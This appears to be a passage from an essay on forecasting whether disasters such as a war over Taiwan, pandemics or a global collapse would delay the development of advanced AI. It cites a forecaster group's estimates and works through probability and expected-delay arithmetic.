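A disaster that delays advanced AI is more likely than one that causes a collapse, because smaller disasters happen more often than larger ones and AI depends on a few places that a small disaster could reach. A war that stopped only Taiwan's chip factories would delay advanced AI by a year or more. A collapse would require a disaster that ruined industry on every continent and kept it from recovering.

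Forecasts reflect this difference. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, gave a combined estimate of 15% for a third world war. Individual estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and the forecasters' comments mostly concern the years up to about 2035. Two of them had in mind a war that killed at least 10 million people, which is little more than 0.1% of humanity. At the rates used here, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has only a 1% to 4% chance of happening over ten years. A war over Taiwan, at 5% a year, has a 40% chance of starting in that time. Severe pandemics, solar storms and financial crises also add to the risk of delay.

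The average delay can be a misleading measure of these risks. Suppose advanced AI is three years away. A war over Taiwan has a 14% chance of coming first and might delay AI by three years, so it adds about five months to the average wait. A collapse with a yearly risk of 0.05% has only a 0.15% chance of coming first, but if recovery took 1,000 years it would add 18 months. The collapse is about 90 times less likely than the war but adds more to the average, and it hardly changes the median. A government planning for the next decade should therefore allow for the war, while the collapse matters mainly to people who care what happens over centuries.
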